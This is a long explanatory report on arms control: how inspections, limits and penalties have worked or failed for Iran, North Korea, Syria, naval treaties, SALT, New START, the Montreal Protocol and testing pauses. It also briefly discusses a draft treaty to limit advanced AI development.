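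The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its ordinary safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which took effect again on 28 September.

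The procedure worked as written, since Russia and China could not block it. But both countries called it unlawful and refused to recognise the sanctions, and Iran was already under severe American ones, so the added penalty was smaller than it had looked in 2015. Using the procedure also damaged what remained of the inspections. Iran and the IAEA had signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September for inspectors to return. Iran formally ended it on 20 November, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the text of an IAEA report from November 2026.

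### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to Iran's other nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear sites. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency treats as a significant quantity. The agency does not know how much is left or where it is. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock probably survived the 2025 strikes.

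The agency doesn't know exactly where one of the declared plants is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But a stock of this size would fit in a few dozen containers, which a satellite is far less likely to find than a rebuilt plant.

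In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. Russia and China can each veto any new measure in the Council. Iranian lawmakers have meanwhile introduced bills to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports their argument that supervision brought no security and became "a tool for identifying and targeting" the country's assets. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the government says Iran remains a member. Still, other governments considering whether to admit inspectors will have noticed that inspections did not protect Iran's plants from attack.

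### North Korea and the right to leave

Inspectors caught North Korea early. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so chemists can estimate when somebody last purified a sample. Samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years, so it might have more than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste.

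North Korea refused, and on 12 March announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", provided it gives three months' notice and explains why. It sets no penalty for leaving and does not require a state that leaves to return technology it acquired as a member. In May the Security Council only asked North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained from the vote.

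North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to bring this about. The freeze collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and said only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

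Fourteen years passed between the discovery of the first discrepancies and the test, so other governments had plenty of time to respond. They lacked a penalty that was both severe enough and safe to impose. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, which made a military strike extremely risky, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal and waited until after the test to impose broad ones. By then North Korea already had the weapon, and sanctions could only make it more expensive to keep.

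### Syria's undeclared weapons

The threat of American air strikes pushed Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons. On 21 August 2013 government forces attacked the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, and the United States prepared to strike. Within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last of them had left the country for destruction by June 2014.

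That was a substantial achievement, because nobody could use those chemicals again. But the declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. The OPCW concluded that government forces went on to use both sarin and chlorine. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people.

The Security Council had said in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria broke its promises, but those measures needed a further vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That November, Russia also ended the mandate of the UN-backed team that identified who was responsible for attacks. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck Syria again with Britain and France in 2018. These strikes were too limited to threaten the government's survival, while chemical attacks helped it retake territory. No OPCW member has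 a veto, and in 2018 the members voted to let the organisation name the perpetrators itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, but President Bashar al-Assad could easily bear that penalty.

Inspectors learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to AP (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. The new government also reported ingredients for sarin and more than 70 munitions, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. A first missile was destroyed in November, Shatta (2026) reports in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, written for the Syrian state news agency. By Defence24's count,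 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about the original declaration are still open.

Roberts wrote in 2001 that few states had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Syria fits that pattern, but Libya and the Soviet Union do not. Muammar Gaddafi was still in power when Libya gave up a secret nuclear programme in December 2003. The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated a treaty on missile defences. The United States had refused to conclude a new treaty on nuclear weapons while the radar stood, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty. The Soviet case is encouraging for agreements between great powers, which can rarely bomb each other but can withhold something the other wants.

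### Writing the penalty and the exit in advance

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty meant to correct several of these weaknesses. A state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. The listed penalties run from extra monitoring and sanctions to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. After leaving, it can still face the same penalties if it pursues the forbidden technology.

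This would close the loophole North Korea used, at least in theory. The terms would be useful even if a departing state kept its chips, because its refusal to surrender them would be a clear violation early in the notice period, and other members would not have to argue about its intentions.

They would work much less well against the two strongest members. The draft gives authority to a council that starts with only the United States and China, and the council must agree by consensus to any short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The threat of military strikes is also hard to believe between nuclear powers, though a smaller country might take it seriously. A default like snapback would help, because trade or chip supplies would stop automatically unless both sides voted to continue them. Each government could still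 refuse to carry it out, but only by openly breaking the agreement.

### What a warning is worth

Inspection can be useful even if nobody punishes the violator, because a warning gives the other side time to protect itself. It can restart its own programme, strengthen its defences or open negotiations. In Gan's example, a country that learns of a breakout in time gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. The violator can expect this kind of response because it benefits the country making it, whereas sanctions and air strikes harm the country that uses them. The United States did this when it left the INF Treaty over Russia's banned missile, which freed it to build its own.

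The North Korean case also supports this argument. The discrepancies found in 1992 led to a freeze that held back plutonium production for eight years, although North Korea still built a bomb eventually. If the first sign of the programme had been a nuclear test, it would have been too late for a freeze.

However, governments that find a violation sometimes keep it secret. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified American documents, found that US leaders hid nuclear violations when they believed that a state's progress was irreversible and that revealing it would lead others to break the rules too. Otherwise they tended to share what they knew. Secrecy may make an agreement last longer, but it gives the violator's neighbours less time to prepare.

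Warnings can also prompt an attack. Israel had prepared its June 2025 attack long before the IAEA board's vote, so the vote probably did not cause it, but years of reports on Iran's growing stock had strengthened the case for acting before it was too late. The bombing damaged the enrichment plants and probably lengthened Iran's breakout time. It also ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was, so if Iran now tried to make a bomb, the first warning would probably have to come from spies or satellites.

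## Limits on numbers, production and activity

Other governments worried about how quickly Iran could build a bomb. That ability can't be measured directly, so the negotiators of the 2015 deal limited the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of enriched uranium Iran could have. Every limit relies on a measurable substitute of this kind, and anyone who still wants what the limit restricts will look for ways to get it that the limit doesn't cover.

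Limits come in several kinds. A ceiling on stocks sets how much a party may have at one time. A cap on production sets how much it may make in a year, so its stock can keep growing. A ban, like the one in the INF Treaty, can apply to stocks or production. A limit on testing leaves existing weapons alone but makes it harder to develop new ones. A moratorium is a pause on an activity, for a set time or until a condition is met. Governments can often declare one without a treaty, so they can start and end it quickly.

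### Battleships and the Washington treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at a cost that alarmed their treasuries. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing dozens of ships that the three should scrap or leave unfinished, starting with America's. Together with France and Italy, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It set long-run ceilings of 525,000 tons of battleships each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building any for ten years.

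Tonnage was a sensible thing to count because a battleship takes years to build, in a yard that is hard to hide, and its size gives a fair idea of its guns and armour. The treaty had no inspectors, but it set a common definition of tonnage, since navies weighed their ships in different ways. This was the weight of a ship with its crew and ammunition aboard, but without fuel or spare boiler water.

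Navies stayed within the treaty's ceiling for the ships it counted. From the signing to the end of 1936, the three largest navies together started only two battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty.

Competition moved into cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit total tonnage, and since few existing cruisers were that big, the maximum became the standard design. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total, partly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It put cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches in a separate category, so Japan built its next class, the *Mogami*, with 6.1-inch guns and declared a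 weight well below the real one. After the limits lapsed, Japan replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

The treaty also helped create the fleets that fought the next war. It capped aircraft carriers too, but let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Few admirals in 1922 thought carriers would matter more than battleships. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had begun as a battleship and a battlecruiser.

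Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio from the start. In December 1934, three years after its army had invaded Manchuria, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Counting ships more accurately would hardly have saved the treaty, because by then Japan's government objected to any limits on its navy. But for nearly fifteen years the treaty had stopped an expensive race to build battleships, which navies then considered the main weapon at sea.

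### Why SALT counted launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so negotiators needed something that satellites could count. Missile silos take months to dig and missile submarines take years to build, and both show up well in satellite photographs. But spare missiles can be stored indoors, and a missile's nose hides its warheads.

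The interim agreement of 26 May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from those satellites.

By then the number of launchers was already a poor measure of destructive power. In 1968 the United States had tested a missile carrying several warheads, each able to hit a different target. Its air force began deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. During the 1970s the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number at least tripled, while the number of launchers barely changed.

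The extra warheads also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. Attacking every silo takes 2,000 warheads.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles needed to attack 1,000 silos | Attacker's missiles left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | None, and half the silos survive |
| 3 | 667 | 333 |
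| 10 | 200 | 800 |

With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up its entire force to destroy half of its enemy's, so both sides could safely wait. With ten, the side that fired first could in theory destroy the other's land-based missiles and keep most of its own. The launcher count is the same in every row. In a real attack, some missiles would fail and submarines would survive to retaliate, but planners on both sides still worried about a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about multiple-warhead missiles before the United States deployed them. SALT did not create these missiles, but it gave governments that could dig no more silos an extra reason to put more warheads on each missile.

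SALT II, signed in June 1979, based its counting on missile flight tests, which could be observed from outside the country even though the warheads in a silo could not. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted towards a separate limit on multiple-warhead weapons. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments largely kept to it until 1986. The first START treaty, in 1991, went further and assigned each launcher a number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that counting launchers then gave a maximum for deployed warheads, which could be higher than the actual number.

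### New START

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting those on missiles ready for use and one for each bomber. Each country could deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty or idle ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the last limit was meant to slow a breakout, because spare launchers would let a country expand its deployed force quickly.

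Both countries met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. The Arms Control Association gives the totals they announced that month.

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 652 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 800 | 779 |

The United States had got below the limits partly by converting some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they could no longer fire nuclear weapons. Russia was not satisfied with the American figures because it objected to how the United States had done the conversions.

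This time negotiators could base the limits on the actual number of warheads, because inspectors could check it. New START allowed each country 18 visits a year to the other's sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened it, and the inspectors counted the warheads under their covers. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* shows that both countries used all 18 visits in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that by 2020 inspectors had made 328 visits and the two governments had exchanged 19,852 notifications about moves and changes in their forces. Each country had therefore made 164 visits in about nine years, almost all that the treaty allowed.

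The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear bases while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia promised to respect the ceilings but stopped sending data and most notifications, and Washington withheld its own in return.

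For the treaty's last three years, the limits were still binding but nobody could check them properly. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying. American officials were highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though they thought it might have slightly exceeded 1,550 warheads for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a rapid build-up, but not a few extra warheads on existing missiles.

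The treaty allowed inspections but covered well under half of Russia's arsenal. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. Roughly 810 strategic warheads were in storage, and about 1,794 more were for shorter-range weapons that no treaty had ever limited. The treaty also undercounted bomber weapons by counting each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles. This rule had a reasonable basis, since bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime and are too slow for a surprise attack. It also gave both countries a reason to prefer bombers to missiles.

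### After New START

Five months before New START was due to expire, Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty capped American and Russian strategic weapons. The United States then rejected the offer. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called the treaty a "bad deal", and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had already said that true arms control was impossible without China.

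That left each government to decide whether to keep observing the limits. Russian officials said they would do so as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In May, Kristensen and colleagues thought Russia still seemed to be below the limits. They also expect outside estimates to become less reliable without declarations to work from. On 12 May Russia successfully tested the Sarmat, a heavy missile, for the first known time since 2022. Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen the launch tubes that the United States had closed on its submarines, with work allowed from March 2026.

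If the United States and Russia expanded their deployed nuclear arsenals, crews could load bombers within days or weeks, because hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles are already stored at the bases. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months, because the submarines have to return to port one by one, and refitting land-based missiles would take years. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines and at most 400 to its land-based missiles. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, thinks that could happen within a few years, while the Federation considers a maximum build-up highly unlikely.

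Diplomacy has produced little so far. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks, but the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks him to give up 2,000 weapons. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the news agency Interfax that there was no reason to expect formal negotiations soon.

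The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a more modest step: the United States, Russia and China could each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to reach that number even if it fills every launcher it has. The Council concedes that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. The limit would use roughly the same unit as SALT, again because satellites can count launchers and no government is likely to admit inspectors soon.

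### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to limit CFCs.

CFCs damage the ozone layer when they are emitted, but they leak from millions of fridges and buildings that nobody could monitor. A fairly small number of chemical plants made them, so the Montreal Protocol capped production and consumption rather than emissions. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Negotiators weighted each gas by the ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-113, for example, counted as 0.8 tonnes against a country's allowance.

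The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved the use of CFCs in richer countries by the end of the century, which was not enough to stop them building up in the air. Suppose factories release 100 tonnes of a gas every year and 2% of the gas in the air breaks down annually. The amount in the air will rise until breakdown matches releases, at 100/0.02, or 5,000 tonnes. If the air holds 1,500 tonnes when governments halve the releases, the amount will still rise to 2,500. A production cap slows the accumulation, but governments had to cut production much further to reverse it. They tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992.

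| CFC production and consumption | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005 |
| Further cut | None | 85% by 2007 |
| End, apart from essential uses | 1996 | 2010 |

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries outside it, or later sell to them, so a country that stayed out lost most of its market. From 1991 a fund financed by richer countries helped factories in developing countries switch away from CFCs, and it has since spent more than $4 billion. Substitutes made the bargain much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs and had replacements to sell.

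Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040, and over Antarctica by around 2066.

Even so, some of the activity shifted to illegal trade and substitute chemicals. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, while developing countries were still allowed to make them. The main replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, do not deplete the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed on a new schedule for reducing them in Kigali in 2016.

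Atmospheric measurements revealed the worst known violation of the Montreal Protocol. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling much more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although every country had reported ending production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who said they used the gas because it was cheap. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. China cracked down, and emissions had dropped back by 2019. The violation lasted several years but could not stay hidden indefinitely because, unlike a warhead in storage, CFC-11 emissions leave a trace in the atmosphere that anyone can measure.

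### Pauses in nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Scientists spent part of the pause learning to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but the governments could not agree on inspections. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers prepared to resume testing. The Soviet Union did so on 1 September 1961, and by early November it had exploded more than fifty devices, including the largest bomb in history.

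In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where outsiders could easily detect them. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but did little to slow weapons development. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists had to estimate a bomb's power from how much the ground shook, which also depends on the local rock. The treaty spent years in what Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* calls "Senate limbo" amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

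The current pause has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in September 1992, just before Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium. President Bill Clinton extended it, and in 1996 governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force, because eight of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it and Russia, also required, has withdrawn its ratification. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested since 1998.

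Governments made better use of this pause in nuclear testing. American laboratories built supercomputers and giant lasers to check ageing warheads without exploding them, which removed much of the pressure to resume testing. An international network of more than 300 stations now monitors for nuclear explosions, and it detected all six North Korean tests. The pause has probably delayed new warhead designs most in countries with little test data. China has carried out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Experts quoted in Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

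In October 2025 Trump nevertheless ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to a department that doesn't test warheads, and that he might have meant missiles. The US government also alleges that China has secretly resumed small tests. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that should help to detect such tests. For now, very small explosions are the hardest part of the ban to check.

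### The pause in virus research

In 2011 two groups of scientists, with American government funding, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that such a virus might escape. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents that year at American government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, the White House paused funding for this kind of experiment. The pause covered research on influenza, SARS and MERS that scientists could reasonably expect to make the virus more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air.

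The limit therefore depended on expectations about experiments that nobody had yet done. That is unavoidable if the aim is to act before a dangerous virus exists, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of scientists and the officials who fund them. The National Institutes of Health first halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them go ahead. In 2016 it asked whether some coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan fell under the pause, and accepted the researchers' argument that they did not. The pause also could not cover work that other governments or private donors funded.

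During the three-year pause in the United States, consultants produced a study of more than a thousand pages on the risks and benefits of the research, and an advisory board recommended a review process. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced one, in which a panel would weigh the riskiest proposals before anyone funded them. The review was well designed, but the panel saw only a handful of proposals because the funding agency decided which ones to send. The pause itself delayed a small number of experiments. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause on this type of dangerous research.

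### When the count misses the danger

A limit restricts only what it covers, and the danger may lie elsewhere. After the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, its signatories competed in building cruisers. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain continued testing there. A sceptic could conclude that limits only redirect an arms race.

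A limit that only redirects an arms race can still slow it. Suppose a navy would have spent $100 million on battleships, and a limit forces it to spend the money on cruisers that add only 60% as much fighting power per dollar. The navy's fighting power then grows 40% less, even though spending hasn't changed. This works only if the substitute is worse. Putting more warheads on existing missiles was cheaper than building new missiles, so a limit on launchers did little to slow the nuclear arms race. The reasoning also assumes that governments know their best option, and in 1922 most admirals did not realise that it was the aircraft carrier.

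A limit based on a crude count can also slow an arms race by making a rival's plans easier to predict. Under New START, American and Russian planners assumed the other side would stay within the limits when they designed new forces. The treaty's count missed thousands of warheads, but neither government had to build for the worst case. This predictability seems the best argument for using a crude count, and it depends on each side being able to see that the other is complying.

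It also helps if negotiators can revise what a limit covers before states start competing in something it doesn't cover. Extending the naval limits to the total number of cruisers took eight years. After SALT I, it took seven years to agree on a rule for multiple warheads, which the Senate then did not ratify. The Montreal Protocol lets members tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, provided that separate majorities of richer and developing countries agree. The change then binds every member without further ratification.

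## When rivals agree to be limited, and whether agreements change behaviour

Governments agree to limits less often than the famous treaties suggest. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify. That total is only slightly higher than the number of wars between states, and works out to roughly one agreement every 17 months. It includes terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, as in the Treaty of Versailles, so the number of voluntary agreements is smaller.

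States could gain much from signing more arms control agreements. Their armed forces cost $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2% of world output. When two rivals each spend another billion dollars without either gaining on the other, they could have agreed to save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states seldom make such agreements.

### How much a rival can safely see

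Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree to limits, but Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete. A government that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival's inspectors go wherever they like, and with thorough enough inspection, neither side would need to trust the other. But inspectors also learn other things. Someone checking a base for banned missiles, for example, also sees how to attack it.

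An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman model this mathematically, with one state that might arm and another that watches it. The numbers below are a simplified illustration.

Suppose a government that arms in secret has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. Success is worth 50 to it and the attempt costs 1, so it can expect to gain 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. The agreement is worth 10 to this government. It loses that 10 if it succeeds, because it will want to show off its new weapon, and also if its rival catches it trying. Let t be the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The chance of losing the agreement is then 0.1 + 0.9t, and cheating does not pay if

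10 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 4

So t must be at least a third. If the government could arm twice as fast, with a 20% chance of success each year, t would have to be at least 88%.

There is also an upper limit on t, the share of attempts detected, because inspectors who raise it also learn things that make an attack more promising. Suppose the watching state's satellites and spies detect 20% of attempts without inspectors, and that keeping the agreement is worth 60 to that state and attacking is worth 40. If every ten percentage points of added detection raise the value of attacking by 5, attacking becomes as good as keeping the agreement when t reaches 60%. If inspectors learn more, so that every ten points add 20, the limit falls to 30%.

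| Situation | Detection needed | Highest safe level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arming, inspectors learn little else | 33% | 60% | Agreement with inspections |
| Fast arming, inspectors learn little else | 88% | 60% | No agreement |
| Slow arming, inspectors learn a lot | 33% | 30% | No agreement |
| Slow arming, satellites alone detect 40% | 33% | Irrelevant | Agreement without inspections |

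Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would learn of any violation at once, so it would be no more exposed than if it had never signed. This seems too optimistic, because a country that has kept an agreement for ten years may have closed its factories and lost its engineers, and it would respond more slowly than one that had never stopped building.

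### Evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did so to protect himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. They also needed access to the security office that ran his bodyguard and had hidden the weapons programmes. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

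American officials mostly took Saddam's refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up and there would have been no war. It is easier to accept that Iraq would have opened up than that there would have been no war, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

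Between the world wars, governments discussed limits on armies and air forces. France insisted on inspections, which had worked in Germany after 1919, but British ministers resisted because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies Britain had. The head of the navy ministry called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. Limits on battleships avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow their construction without any government's permission.

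The first round of US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, produced no agreement. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. In the second round, American negotiators asked for much less, including permanent access to only one missile factory. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections. They concluded that their generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but not dangerous. These changes led to the INF Treaty.

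These histories are good evidence that leaders worried about the trade-off, since many said so in private, but weaker evidence that it was the main obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an obstacle that can arise earlier, when each side holds out for better terms and the two never get as far as discussing inspections. The 1927 naval talks in Geneva, which broke down over cruisers, fit this explanation better.

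The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that even a government bent on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. Governments have also signed limits in the hope of gaining an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But a limit has to leave both sides better off than a race would, and there may be no such limit if one government is confident of winning the race.

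### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) start from the fact that nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and ask two questions about how the two are related.

One factor in whether rivals agree to limit a technology is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. A battleship has armour and big guns, and a shipyard would need years to turn a cargo ship into one. A military drone may look just like a commercial drone, and its owner can quickly convert one into the other. When the two look alike, inspectors have to get much closer to detect a violation.

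The other question is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because wider use makes it riskier for a country to let inspectors in. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about a country's tanks, but inspectors at a drone factory may learn the weak points of many other drones, where the country would build more in a war, and some trade secrets.

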